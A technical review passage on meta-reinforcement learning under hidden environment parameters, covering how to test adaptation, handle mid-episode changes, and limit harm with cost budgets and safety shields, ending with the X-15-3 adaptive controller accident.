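If the learner isn't given labels, the environments have to differ enough for it to sort its episodes by environment afterwards. Kwon and colleagues require every action in every state to have noticeably different consequences in any two environments. They also require either a good initial model or further conditions that let the learner build one. In a small simulation with seven environments, a learner with a good initial model did as well as one that received the labels, while a learner with a poor initial model settled on an inferior policy.

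Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, who list hidden-parameter MDPs among the other names for this problem, worked out how long the episodes must be. Let δ be the smallest difference, in total variation distance, between the next-state probabilities of any two environments. Learning from a polynomial number of episodes then requires, up to a constant,

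H ≥ log(L/ε) / δ²

and slightly longer episodes are sufficient. After about that many steps, the history identifies the environment with an error probability of at most ε. For 100 environments, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.2, the formula gives 230 steps. Ten times as many environments raise this only to 288, but halving δ raises it to 921. Similar environments are much more of a problem than numerous ones.

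A gentle push in the ten-box example has the same result on both floors, so δ is zero and the guarantee no longer applies. Chen and colleagues also give a weaker condition, which requires the environments to differ only when the agent follows an optimal policy. The ten-box floors meet this condition because the best policy starts with a hard push, but the learning guarantee then needs extra assumptions.

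### Four ways to lower the cost

PEARL needs much less data because it reuses old data, but this restricts its design. Rakelly and colleagues couldn't get reasonable results from an existing recurrent method that learns from old data. A version of PEARL with a recurrent encoder trained more slowly but performed about as well as the original, provided the policy learned from shuffled individual steps. Performance dropped steeply when the policy learned from whole sequences. Old data is therefore easiest to reuse with an encoder that ignores the order of the steps, even where that order is informative.

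Privileged information from a simulator can further reduce the amount of training needed. In a navigation task with a reward only near the goal, Rakelly and colleagues trained PEARL with a dense reward, which guided it throughout the task. PEARL needed about 1 million steps, compared with about 100 million for an earlier method also trained with the dense reward. They describe training without it as extremely difficult, because the agent would have to solve many sparse-reward tasks from scratch. Using privileged information requires a simulator that can provide it, and a policy that receives φ directly gets no practice at probing the environment to infer it.

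A learned model can simulate some of the missing environments. Rimon and colleagues placed a Gaussian around each task description that VariBAD had learned, sampled new descriptions from these Gaussians, and used the decoder to simulate the corresponding environments. Training on these "dream environments" as well as the real ones improved returns modestly with 20 or 30 training goals. It made no difference with 10, where the real examples were too sparse, or with 40, where VariBAD was already nearly optimal. Any errors in the model also carry over to the policy.

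More efficient memory reduces computation but not the number of environment steps. For five episodes of 100 steps, a standard transformer compares all 500 steps with one another, which takes 250,000 comparisons. ECET compares steps only within each episode and then compares the five episode summaries, which takes about 50,000 comparisons in total, or 10,000 per episode if the episodes are processed in parallel. ECET can save more by sampling only some of the steps from each episode, but the sample may omit the one slip that revealed the friction.

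## Testing whether an agent adapts

An agent can do well in an unfamiliar environment without having learned anything about it. Its usual behavior may happen to work on every floor in the test, or its reward may rise during the episode only because it started from rest. A test of adaptation has to rule out such explanations.

### Which policies to compare

A basic test has six steps:

1. Draw the test environments and random seeds once, and use the same ones for every policy.
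2. Train an informed policy that receives φ as an input. Its score serves as the ceiling.
3. Train the best fixed policy, which has no memory and makes no updates, for the highest average return over the family.
4. Run the agent as designed.
5. Run the agent again with its memory cleared or its updates disabled, as Najar and colleagues did when they switched off METTA's gradient steps.
6. Record the reward at every step, and keep the episodes that end early.

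The first three scores give the share of the possible benefit that the agent achieves:

(agent − fixed) / (informed − fixed)

In the ten-box example this is (18 − 10) / (20 − 10), or 0.8. No agent that has to infer the friction can score higher. If the informed and fixed policies score almost the same, the test can't show adaptation, and the tester needs a different environment family.

Clearing an agent's memory shows how heavily the agent relies on it, while comparing the agent with a fixed policy shows how much it gains from having memory. For Rapid Motor Adaptation, the cleared agent performed worse than the fixed policy.

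Clearing the memory can also remove the agent's knowledge of the time, which is unrelated to φ. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) examines a task in XLand-MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, where episodes last at most 32 steps and the reward for success at step t is 1 − 0.9t/32. The value of a position therefore depends on the time left. A recurrent network can count steps, but a network whose memory is erased at every step cannot, so in training it has to average the early and late values of the same view. When the memory-free networks received the time as an extra input, they came within 3 to 5 percentage points of the recurrent network on new maps, so most of the apparent benefit of memory came from knowing the time. A cleared-memory control should therefore receive the time as an input whenever the time left matters.

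*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) suggests a check that leaves the memory working. The tester keeps the current observation the same, changes the context, and measures how much the action probabilities shift. That shift must also raise the return when the context contains better evidence. In the ten-box example, the tester could show the agent a record in which a hard push lost 3 points, then one in which it gained 3. An agent that adapts should push gently after the first and hard after the second.

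### Plot the return against time

An average over the episode can hide adaptation completely. Suppose the penalty for overshooting in the ten-box example is 19 points instead of 3. The table gives average points over the two floors.

| Policy | First push | Each later push | Total, 10 boxes | Total, 20 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gentle | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| One hard push, then the right choice | −8 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
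| Receives the friction | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |

Over ten boxes, the first two policies have the same average return, but only the second improves. A plot of reward against push number shows this improvement and also the second policy's poor first push, which may matter more to the robot's owner than the nine good ones after it.

A rising reward curve does not by itself show that an agent is adapting. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) tests controllers on robots with different bodies, and the reward climbs slowly at first because the robots have to get moving. An informed policy has to accelerate too, so the tester should plot the gap between its reward and the agent's at each step. If the gap shrinks, the agent is probably learning information that the informed policy already had.

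The plot should also cover enough of the episode. When Akkaya and colleagues disabled a joint of their simulated hand from the start, the hand's speed and reliability kept improving over all 50 cube flips, so a test of ten flips would have missed much of the improvement.

### Inside and outside the training range

An interpolation test uses unseen environments inside the range covered in meta-training, and an extrapolation test uses environments outside it. Passing an interpolation test is often weak evidence of adaptation. Suppose an agent is trained on two floors, one where the right push is 4 newtons and one where it is 6. A policy that can't adapt and always pushes with 5 newtons is off by 1 newton on both training floors, but exactly right on an unseen floor that needs 5. In an extrapolation test on a floor that needs 9 newtons, it is off by 4.

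*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also found that two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, interpolated fairly successfully without any special method for adapting, and that they generalised better than RL² agents built on them. Extrapolation was harder than interpolation. The ranking may not hold for newer memory agents, but the interpolation results show that ordinary training can be enough to pass an interpolation test.

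Failing an interpolation test is more informative than passing one, as when SCOUT struggled to pick up bars whose centre of mass lay between the segments it had trained on. With several hidden parameters, a tester can make interpolation harder by leaving some combinations out of training. For example, an agent could train on light boxes on slippery floors and heavy boxes on rough ones, then be tested with a light box on a rough floor.

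For extrapolation, the tester should report scores at several distances beyond the edge of the range, because a single point can't show whether performance declines gradually or collapses. An informed policy trained only inside the range may be a poor ceiling because it may perform badly with an unfamiliar φ, as happened with Yu and colleagues' longer poles, so the tester should train a separate informed policy on the outer range. If that policy also fails, the environment may be too hard for the robot's motors, in which case the agent's failure isn't evidence about its ability to adapt.

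### What common benchmarks hide

Many common benchmarks hide the goal from the agent but keep the physics the same. CARL instead adds adjustable quantities, such as gravity or pole length, to familiar control problems, and the designer chooses whether the agent can see them.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to infer | Tests hidden dynamics? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World ML1 | Position of the goal | No |
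| Meta-World ML10 and ML45 | Type of task, sometimes also the goal | No |
| MuJoCo running tasks | Target speed or direction | No |
| MuJoCo walker with a randomised body | Body parameters | Yes |
| CARL with its quantities hidden | Physical parameters | Yes |

The second row has "sometimes" because sources disagree about whether the goal is visible. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) says that the meta-learning versions blank out the goal's coordinates, but Najar and colleagues describe the goal in ML10 as visible. A paper that uses the benchmark should say whether the goal was visible.

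Whether a test varies the reward or the dynamics affects which agents score well. In a typical speed task, the reward is minus the difference between the robot's speed and the target. If the robot runs at 1 metre per second and receives −0.5, the target is either 0.5 or 1.5, and one more reward at another speed shows which. An agent that reads rewards can solve this in two steps, but Rapid Motor Adaptation never could, because its module reads only states and actions. On a floor with unknown friction, those states and actions may be all the evidence it needs. A designer therefore can't use a ranking from speed tasks to choose an agent for that floor.

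Meta-World's standard scoring also doesn't measure adaptation within the first episode, because McLean and colleagues evaluate meta-learning agents after ten adaptation episodes (K = 10).

### How a rewritten reward changed the rankings

Meta-World has had two sets of reward functions. In the original, V1, the reward for picking up and placing an object could reach about 1,200 per step. The developers later replaced it with V2, where rewards range from 0 to 10, but papers kept comparing scores across the two versions. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) had already attributed the difference between its baseline scores and the original ones to this change.

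McLean and colleagues reran several methods on both sets. The table shows success rates on MT10, where one agent learns ten tasks and is always given the current task's identity. The published column comes from the paper that introduced MOORE.

| Method | Published comparison | All on V1 | All on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |

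Soft Modularization looked much weaker than the other methods because its published score used the V1 rewards and theirs used V2. With the same rewards, it performs as well as MOORE or better. The order is less certain on the 50-task version, where McLean and colleagues report 65.8% for Soft Modularization but give MOORE 65.3% in one table and 72.0% in another.

The reward rewrite also affected meta-reinforcement learning, where the agent has to infer its task. On ML10 and ML45, MAML and RL² show no statistical difference with V2 rewards. With V1 rewards, RL² does much worse, matching its low score in the original Meta-World paper. McLean and colleagues think this is likely because RL² takes the last reward as an input and the very large V1 rewards were not rescaled. The low score therefore probably reflects the scale of the rewards rather than a weakness of learning through memory.

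The 2025 release of Meta-World lets users choose between two versions of the reward functions. Anyone comparing agents on Meta-World should state which version they used and rerun the baselines instead of copying old scores.

### When the environment changes during the episode

All the tests above keep φ constant within an episode. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) points out that real payloads shift and motors weaken during a run, and it varies the physics within training episodes. But it evaluates policies with constant physics, so its scores don't show how well an agent recovers from a change.

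Run and Ding's survey covers agents whose weights stay fixed while the environment changes. More context gives such an agent more evidence as long as the environment stays constant. After a change, the older context describes the previous environment, and an agent that keeps relying on it will confidently choose wrong actions.

A belief calculation shows how this delays the agent. As in the earlier example, a hard push sends a box too far 80% of the time on a slippery floor and 20% of the time on a rough one. Each long slide multiplies the odds of "slippery" by 4, and each short one divides them by 4. Suppose a robot starts with even odds and makes ten hard pushes on a slippery floor. It will typically see eight long slides and two short ones, which raises the odds that the floor is slippery to 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1.

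Now the floor becomes rough. Ten more pushes typically produce eight short slides and two long ones, which only returns the odds to even. A robot with no earlier experience would typically have favoured "rough" after its first push. After 100 pushes on the slippery floor, the experienced robot would need about 100 more on the rough floor to return to even odds. The delay comes from the robot's model, which assumes that floors never change, and not from Bayes' rule.

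### Measuring recovery

Run and Ding recommend several measures that an average return would hide. The first is recovery time, the number of steps k after a change until the agent's return, averaged over a short window, reaches a chosen fraction α of what an optimal policy would earn:

average agent return from step k ≥ α × average optimal return from step k

With α = 0.9, for example, the agent counts as recovered when it earns 90% of the optimum. This threshold works only when the returns are positive. An agent that never adapted may also have a short recovery time. The always-gentle robot "recovers" instantly when the friction drops from high to low, because gentle pushes were already right for the new floor.

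Dynamic regret helps expose such cases. It adds up how far the agent falls short of a policy that is always optimal for the current environment. With the original ten-box rewards, a robot that has been pushing hard on a high-friction floor loses 3 points on its first push after friction drops. A gentle push would have earned 1, so its regret is 4, but the overshoot immediately reveals the change. A robot that has settled on gentle pushes keeps earning 1 point per box after friction rises. It sees no sign of the change, so it keeps pushing gently and adds 2 points of regret on every remaining box. A test needs to include both increases and decreases in friction to catch this failure.

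The third measure is sensitivity to stale evidence:

return with valid context − return with the same context plus stale evidence

Run and Ding stress that the two contexts should differ only in the stale material, which should have been good evidence before the change, such as a record of a highly successful episode. Weak evidence is too easy to ignore. They also suggest varying the length of the history before the change while keeping the evidence after it the same. For the robot in the belief calculation, recovery time would increase with that length. For an agent that handles changes well, it should stay nearly constant.

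The test works only if the agent keeps its memory when the environment changes. If the tester clears the memory or announces the new environment, the agent no longer has to work out which of its earlier inferences are out of date.

### Forgetting, detecting and retrieving

The simplest way to keep old evidence from slowing adaptation is to discard it. An agent that uses only its last ten pushes will usually favour the new floor after about six pushes on it, however long it spent on the old one. But its belief never draws on more than ten pushes, even if the floor never changes. On a constant slippery floor, an agent with a ten-push window wrongly favours "rough" about 0.6% of the time. A five-push window cuts the response time to about three pushes but raises the error rate to about 6%.

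Change detection keeps the whole history until something unexpected happens. For example, it could discard the history after several short slides in a row. The table gives the average waiting times for the same two floors.

| Short slides in a row | Delay after a real change | Time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 pushes | 155 pushes |
| 4 | 7 pushes | 780 pushes |
| 5 | 10 pushes | 3,900 pushes |

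Each false alarm makes the agent discard good evidence. Murillo-González and Liu use a more sophisticated detector, and they tested their method on a simulated quadrotor in randomly changing wind as well as on their ground vehicle. No detector can pick up a change that doesn't affect the data, so the robot that always pushes gently would have to try a hard push now and then. If the floor stays low-friction, each hard push loses 4 points, so trying one every 20 boxes lowers the score by an average of 0.2 points a box.

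Selective retrieval stores old experience outside the context and retrieves the parts that seem relevant. It is most useful when an earlier environment returns, because an agent that has forgotten that environment must relearn it. Choosing what to retrieve is difficult. Run and Ding warn that a search for similar observations can return records from a floor that looked the same but had different friction, and that a search for high returns tends to retrieve behaviour that once succeeded but no longer works. In an environment that hasn't changed, each search takes time and leaves out valid evidence. For example, an agent that averages 20 retrieved readings instead of all 1,000 has about seven times as much noise in its estimate.

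Run and Ding call for at least one test in which the agent should discard old context and one in which it should recover it. Adding episodes in which nothing changes would measure how much the method for handling changes lowers performance when it isn't needed.

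## Limiting harm while the agent is still learning the environment

An agent on an unfamiliar floor has to act before it has learned the friction, and some early mistakes can't be undone. In the original ten-box example, the robot could recover from an overshoot. Now suppose that a hard push on a low-friction floor wrecks the robot, which ends the episode with a loss of 30 points. Each gentle push now also gives a reading of the friction that is right four times in five. As before, a gentle push earns 1 point, a successful hard push earns 3, and the two floors are equally likely.

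As in the earlier belief calculation, each reading changes the odds by a factor of 4, so two high readings at the start make high friction 16 times as likely as low. The robot's belief in high friction is then 16/17, and a hard push has a 1/17 (5.9%) chance of a crash.

With eight boxes left, pushing hard from here on earns 24 points if friction is high, so a hard push now is worth 24 × 16/17 − 30 × 1/17, or 20.8 points on average. Making one more gentle push and then playing as well as possible is worth 19.7. The reward-optimal robot therefore accepts the 5.9% risk. It would have waited after only one high reading, because a hard push was then worth 15.6 points and waiting was worth 18.9.

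Suppose the robot's owner allows a hard push only if its chance of causing a crash is at most 1%. When high readings outnumber low ones by k, that chance is 1/(1 + 4ᵏ). It is 1.5% when k = 3 and 0.4% when k = 4, so the robot can push hard only when high readings outnumber low ones by at least four.

| Lead of high readings before pushing hard | Average return | Crash chance at the first hard push | Episodes that end in a crash |
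|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (reward-optimal) | 15.6 | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 15.0 | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 13.7 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Never push hard | 10.0 | none | 0% |

The limit reduces the robot's reward by about 2 points per episode. Maximizing reward alone would not lead the robot to give up those points, because the reward-optimal policy takes the risk even with the 30-point crash penalty included.

The owner could raise the penalty instead, but its effect depends on everything else in the reward. If a successful hard push earned 30 points instead of 3 and a crash still lost 30, the reward-optimal robot would push hard immediately and crash half the time. The owner would need a new penalty whenever the rewards or the episode length changed. A separate constraint sets the acceptable risk directly, although it still relies on the agent's prior. If nine floors in ten had low friction, a lead of four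 would leave a 3.4% chance of a crash.

### Three places to put the limit

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function to the reward function. The cost measures harm, such as the number of collisions, and the agent has a cost budget d for each episode. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) extend this to an agent that adapts over several episodes. If G(k) is the return of episode k and C(k) is its total cost, the problem is to

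maximise E[ Σ G(k) ] subject to E[ C(k) ] ≤ d for every episode k

The limit applies from the first episode, so the agent gets no free period in which harm doesn't count.

This constraint limits expected cost, so harmless runs can offset a very harmful one. If the limit is an average of one collision per run, an agent that has no collisions in 99 runs and 100 in the next still meets it. In the crash example, suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01. A robot that waits for a lead of three meets this limit, because only 0.7% of its episodes end in a crash when averaged over both floors. But every crash happens on the low-friction floor, where the rate is 1.5%, above the limit.

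A limit on every episode is stricter than a limit on the average, since it requires C(k) ≤ d each time. If the limit allows no crashes, the robot can never push hard, because no finite number of 80% readings completely rules out low friction. Designers often have to settle for a high probability of meeting the limit.

The owner's 1% rule applies each time the robot considers a hard push, so it limits the risk at each step. These small risks can add up over an episode. If each of 100 steps had an independent 1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful step would be 63%.

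### A budget the policy can see

Moeini and colleagues introduce SCARED, which trains a transformer to keep within a budget that the user can change after training. Each round of training has six steps:

1. Draw an environment and a cost budget.
2. Let the agent play a series of episodes there, with its context carrying over. The context records costs as well as rewards.
3. Give the policy the budget as an input at the start of each episode, and subtract every cost from it as the episode goes on.
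4. Train one critic to predict future reward and another to predict future cost.
5. Update the policy towards higher predicted reward, and penalise predicted cost in episodes that went over budget.
6. Adjust the size of the penalty.

The penalty's size is a number λ, called a multiplier. The usual approach would give every episode its own multiplier, because every episode has its own constraint. This fixes the number of episodes in advance, and the later multipliers get fewer updates when a training run contains fewer episodes. SCARED uses one multiplier for all of them. The policy maximises

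E[ Σ G(k) ] − λ Σ max(0, E[C(k)] − d)

and after each policy update, λ changes by a step of size η according to the worst episode:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · maxₖ(E[C(k)] − d))

Suppose the budget is 5 and three episodes have expected costs of 9, 6 and 2. They exceed the budget by 4, 1 and 0, so the penalty is 5λ, and λ then rises by 4η. Without the max(0, ·) in the policy's objective, the last episode, which is 3 under budget, would cancel 3 of the 5 units of excess from the other two.

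Moeini and colleagues prove that if neither the policy nor λ changes any further under this procedure, the policy solves the constrained problem. The proof assumes that a solution exists and that the problem meets certain regularity conditions. It doesn't show that training will reach such a point. Training can also enforce the budget only in the environments sampled during training.

SCARED was tested in environments where the obstacles had been moved. In one task, the agent has to find a hidden goal on a 9 × 9 grid with, for example, 25 hidden obstacles. It receives a penalty of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle. In training, goals and obstacles cluster near the centre, where the agent starts, but in testing they cluster near the edge. A square four steps from the centre is about a seventh as likely as the centre to hold an obstacle in training, but seven times as likely in testing.

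Moeini and colleagues describe this as extrapolation, but their proof that the two distributions separate completely holds only in the limit of infinitely strong clustering. At the strength they used, every square can hold an obstacle in both training and testing, so the layouts the agent meets in testing can also appear in training, though some do so at different rates.

The other tasks were a continuous version of the grid, with two simulated wheeled robots, and a running task, with two robots whose target speeds were within the training range but not seen in training. None of these tasks had hidden dynamics. SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in all five environments. It also achieved higher returns when given larger budgets, and nearly all its episodes stayed within budget.

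The comparison included three other methods:

- Safe Algorithm Distillation is algorithm distillation with a safe reinforcement-learning algorithm as the teacher. It adapted more slowly on the grid, where it also used about 4 million environment steps to SCARED's 1 million. With the wheeled robots its return improved but its cost did not fall, and with the four-legged runner its cost rose while its return fell.
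- MAML with a penalty on cost failed to combine safety with good performance in any environment.
- SafeMeta earned higher returns on the speed tasks but did not reduce its violations.

Xu and Zhu's *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces SafeMeta, which calculates a safe policy update for each new task with a closed-form formula. Moeini and colleagues describe its guarantee as "anytime" safety, meaning that the constraint should hold throughout adaptation. SafeMeta violated the constraint in their tests, even though they used Xu and Zhu's own implementation. The violations are a warning about relying on the guarantee in practice, but they don't disprove the theorem, because the tests may not have met its assumptions.

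SCARED has a more basic limitation for a robot that can wreck itself. Its agent finds hidden obstacles by hitting them, and then avoids them. This is reasonable if a collision only scratches the paint, but in the crash example, the first crash ends the episode, so the agent cannot use what it learned.

### Predicting the result before acting

A shield checks an agent's proposed actions at run time and replaces those it predicts to be unsafe. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) present a shield that has to predict what an action will do without knowing the environment's gravity, damping, mass, inertia or friction.

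Its predictions come from a function encoder, which writes the next state as a weighted sum:

ŝ' = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₙgₙ(s, a)

The functions g₁ to gₙ are neural networks trained on recorded episodes from many environments and then kept fixed. In a new environment, only the weights b change. The agent uses least squares to find the weights that best fit the transitions so far. Suppose a box slides a distance proportional to the force a, so a single function g = a is enough. If pushes of 1 and 2 newtons move the box 0.5 and 0.9 metres, the best weight is (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.9)/(1² + 2²), or 0.46 metres per newton. The calculation stays fast as data accumulate, and the policy also receives the weights as a description of the environment.

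The shield then needs a bound on its prediction error. Conformal prediction computes this bound, Γ, from past errors. With 99 recorded errors and a failure probability δ of 2%, Γ is the 98th smallest error. A new error will exceed Γ at most 2% of the time if the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

A moving robot breaks this condition because each state depends on earlier actions. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version, which keeps adjusting Γ to hold the failure rate near its target. Their safety theorem assumes that the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. They need data to calculate Γ, so they don't apply the bound in the first 100 steps of each episode, when the agent knows least about its environment.

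Even after that, the recorded errors come only from actions the robot has taken. If the ten-box robot has only pushed gently, its small errors are weak evidence about how badly it might predict the result of a hard push.

At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. If the robot is far enough from any hazard that no single action could reach it, let the policy act freely.
2. Otherwise, sample several actions from the policy and predict the next state for each.
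3. Score each action by its predicted clearance from the hazard minus 2Γ, which allows for errors in the positions of both the robot and the hazard.
4. Choose at random among the best of the actions with positive scores.
5. If no score is positive, take the action with the highest score anyway.

An action that leaves 10 cm of clearance beyond the required distance passes when Γ is 3 cm and fails when Γ is 6 cm. Because of the last step, the shield can still carry out an action it predicts to be unsafe.

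This exception appears in the theorem. Let ε be the probability that no action passes the filter at a given step. If an action does pass, the chance of harm is at most δ. If none passes, the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1. The expected cost of the step is then at most

δ(1 − ε) + ε = δ + ε(1 − δ)

Averaged over a very long run, the bound is δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where ε̄ is the average of ε. With δ = 2%, the bound is 2% if a safe action always exists, but 6.9% if no action passes the shield's check at 5% of steps. The theorem does not limit ε̄, and Kwon and colleagues say it can be guaranteed to be zero only with complete knowledge of the dynamics. For example, a robot that looks only one or two steps ahead may already be moving too fast to avoid an obstacle when the shield reacts.

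The bound also applies to an average over an infinitely long run, so a burst of harm in the first few seconds does not affect it. Even a 2% rate allows 20 harmful steps in 1,000.

Kwon and colleagues also added a safety term to the policy's training objective. It discourages actions near which the policy is likely to incur high long-term costs, so the shield has less to correct.

They tested the combination on two simulated robots with four tasks each, such as reaching a goal among obstacles. In training, they multiplied the physical parameters by values between 0.3 and 1.7. In testing, they used values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and more obstacles. They trained each method with three random seeds and tested each resulting policy for 100 episodes.

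In these tests, the combination balanced return and cost better than six other safe reinforcement-learning methods, even though those methods received the true parameters. The robot was close enough to a hazard to trigger the full check in 7 to 29% of steps, and the system took 5 to 45% longer per episode than the algorithm it was built on.

The training results are less clear. In one experiment, Kwon and colleagues varied how many actions the shield samples, which gives 32 combinations of task and sample size. With the shield, the rate of costly steps was lower than the underlying algorithm's in only 19. Sampling more actions did not consistently improve the results, which they attribute mainly to errors in the predicted states. With three seeds, many of the differences are also smaller than the variation between runs.

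### Checking actions against what is left of the budget

SCARED gives its policy the remaining budget as an input, but nothing stops the policy from choosing an action that is likely to exceed that budget. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, May 2026 preprint) adds a shield that checks actions. It uses SCARED as the underlying policy and trains several extra networks to predict each action's future cost from the context. To be cautious, the shield uses the highest of these predictions, Q⁺. The action's safety margin is B − Q⁺, where B is the remaining budget.

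An action with a positive margin keeps its full weight. For any other action, the shield multiplies the weight by

exp(−(Q⁺ − B))

Suppose 2 units of budget remain and the policy is choosing equally between two actions, with predicted costs of 1.5 and 4. The second action's weight falls to e⁻², or about 0.14, so the robot still chooses it about 12% of the time. Kwon and colleagues also tried removing actions whose predicted cost exceeded the budget. This gave similar results in most environments, but they preferred reducing the weights because that is less sensitive to prediction errors.

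They tested the shield on the same five environments as SCARED. The table shows its average effect across all the budgets tested, relative to SCARED alone.

| Environment | Change in return | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with hidden obstacles | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| Point robot, hidden obstacles | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| Car robot, hidden obstacles | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| Four-legged runner | +31.0% | −74.2% |
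| Two-legged runner | −39.1% | −81.3% |

On the two-legged runner, the shield was too cautious. The extra networks also made their largest prediction errors there, which may explain why.

In tests with the point and car robots, the shield raised costs at first, so it made matters worse for a robot that has to be safe in its first episode. Its cost fell below SCARED's in the third episode for the point robot and the second for the car. From then on, it was 25% lower for the point robot and 20% lower for the car, compared with only 2% and 1% over all episodes and budgets.

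Kwon and colleagues' formal objective permits this because it limits the average cost over all test episodes, so low costs later can compensate for a dangerous start. SCARED's objective instead limits the expected cost of each episode. The shield also exceeded some budgets close to zero, where small prediction errors matter most. An owner who wants to prevent irreversible crashes needs a budget that low.

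Their theorem limits how much the safety margin can shrink in one step, and that limit depends on the errors in the learned networks. The margin is only a prediction, and they say that the analysis does not certify the safety of the complete system.

### Shields with a proof

None of the guarantees so far cover the case where no safe action is available. A proof-based shield prevents this case by keeping the agent out of situations from which it can't recover. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, by Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), illustrates this with a train that must stop before a point e on the track.

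The train is at position x with speed v. It can brake at a rate B or accelerate at a rate A, and its controller chooses again at least every T seconds. The shield allows it to accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The first three terms give the train's position after accelerating for another T seconds, and the last gives the distance it would then need to stop. If the condition fails, the shield makes the train brake. An expert uses a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to show that a train following this rule never passes e. Braking always works as a fallback because the train accelerates only when it could still stop in time afterwards.

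The rule needs a known braking rate, but wet rails or a heavy load can change it. Feng and colleagues therefore model the actual acceleration as m·u + n, where u is the commanded acceleration and m and n are unknown. The shield starts with safe bounds on both numbers and assumes the weakest braking they allow. As the train measures its own acceleration, statistical inference tightens the bounds.

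Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second, n is zero, and full braking is nominally 1 metre per second squared. If m is known only to be at least 0.5, the shield has to allow 400 metres for stopping. Once measurements show that m is at least 0.8, 250 metres is enough, so the train can keep its speed for another 150 metres. The designer must also prove that tighter bounds never make a previously safe state unsafe.

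This approach suits an agent that must be careful from its first action, because the shield is stricter when the agent knows less about its environment. The bounds are statistical, so the overall guarantee is probabilistic, and it depends on the expert's equations and the assumed measurement noise. The expert must know how the hidden parameters enter the dynamics, but not their values. That is feasible for a train but much harder for a legged robot on loose rubble.

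### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| SCARED | Expected cost in each episode | Training reaches a solution, and the new environment resembles those in training |
| Adaptive Shielding | Long-run share of costly steps | Prediction errors stay within the bound at the stated rate, and a safe action is usually available |
| Latent Q-Barrier Shielding | Loss of predicted safety margin in one step | The learned networks make small errors |
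| Proof-based shield | Probability of ever reaching an unsafe state | The equations, the noise model and the initial bounds are correct |

Of the methods in this group, only Adaptive Shielding has been tested with hidden physical parameters outside their training range. The evidence for Adaptive Shielding, SCARED and Latent Q-Barrier Shielding comes entirely from simulation, where a crash does no damage and the cost signal is always accurate. On a real robot, a sensor has to detect the harm, and all of these methods depend on an accurate record of past steps and a correct definition of harm.

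The right choice depends on whether the agent can tolerate harm as a way of learning. If a warehouse robot can take a few light bumps, SCARED's budget is a simple way to trade bumps for speed. A robot that one bad push could wreck needs a safe action, such as the gentle push, and a rule that restricts it to that action until the readings justify more force.

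## Deployed behaviour that earlier tests can miss

A policy without memory gives the same action probabilities for the same observation, so a test of it stays informative after deployment. An adaptive agent's actions also depend on its context, even if its weights are fixed. If each step can turn out in 50 distinguishable ways, ten steps can produce about 10¹⁷ different contexts, and a million test episodes would cover almost none of them.

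Most of these differences needn't matter. In the ten-box example, three memory states are enough, so a tester could check how the robot acts when it has evidence of high friction, evidence of low friction, or none. But this works only if the network treats all the histories in each group alike, and training encouraged this only for the kinds of history it included. Run and Ding add that other software in the system controls which records, summaries and retrieved memories reach the model. A change to that software can change the agent's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

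### Confident errors outside the training family

The robot in the earlier belief calculation expects a hard push to send a box too far 80% of the time on a slippery floor and 20% of the time on a rough one. Suppose it meets a third kind of floor, where this happens half the time. Neither of its hypotheses is right, so it ought to stay undecided. But after 100 pushes, the numbers of long and short slides typically differ by about eight by chance, and each extra slide of the more frequent kind multiplies the odds by 4. The robot then favours one of two wrong answers by about 65,000 to 1, and more pushes tend to make it more confident.

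In 1967, an adaptive flight controller encountered conditions outside its design. The controller, the MH-96, was on the X-15-3, the third X-15 experimental rocket plane built in the American programme and the only one with an adaptive flight control system. On its 65th flight, the X-15-3 went into a spin near Mach 5 and later broke up, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the first and only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

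According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008), the MH-96 multiplied the difference between the aircraft's desired and actual turning rates by a gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly. A high gain makes the response quick and precise, but too high a gain makes the aircraft oscillate. The best gain changed throughout the flight, so the MH-96 measured oscillations at around 0.5 cycles per second, lowering the gain when they exceeded a threshold and raising it otherwise. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3, which used the MH-96, at least as highly as the two aircraft with non-adaptive gains.

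An electrical disturbance began about a minute after the X-15-3's launch. Dydek and colleagues simulated it as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right wing's control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path near peak altitude and fell into a spinning dive, while the gain system began to oscillate. They conclude that the fault took the aircraft's dynamics far outside the model used to design the controller, and that adjusting the gain was no longer enough. Their *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) covers the accident at greater length.

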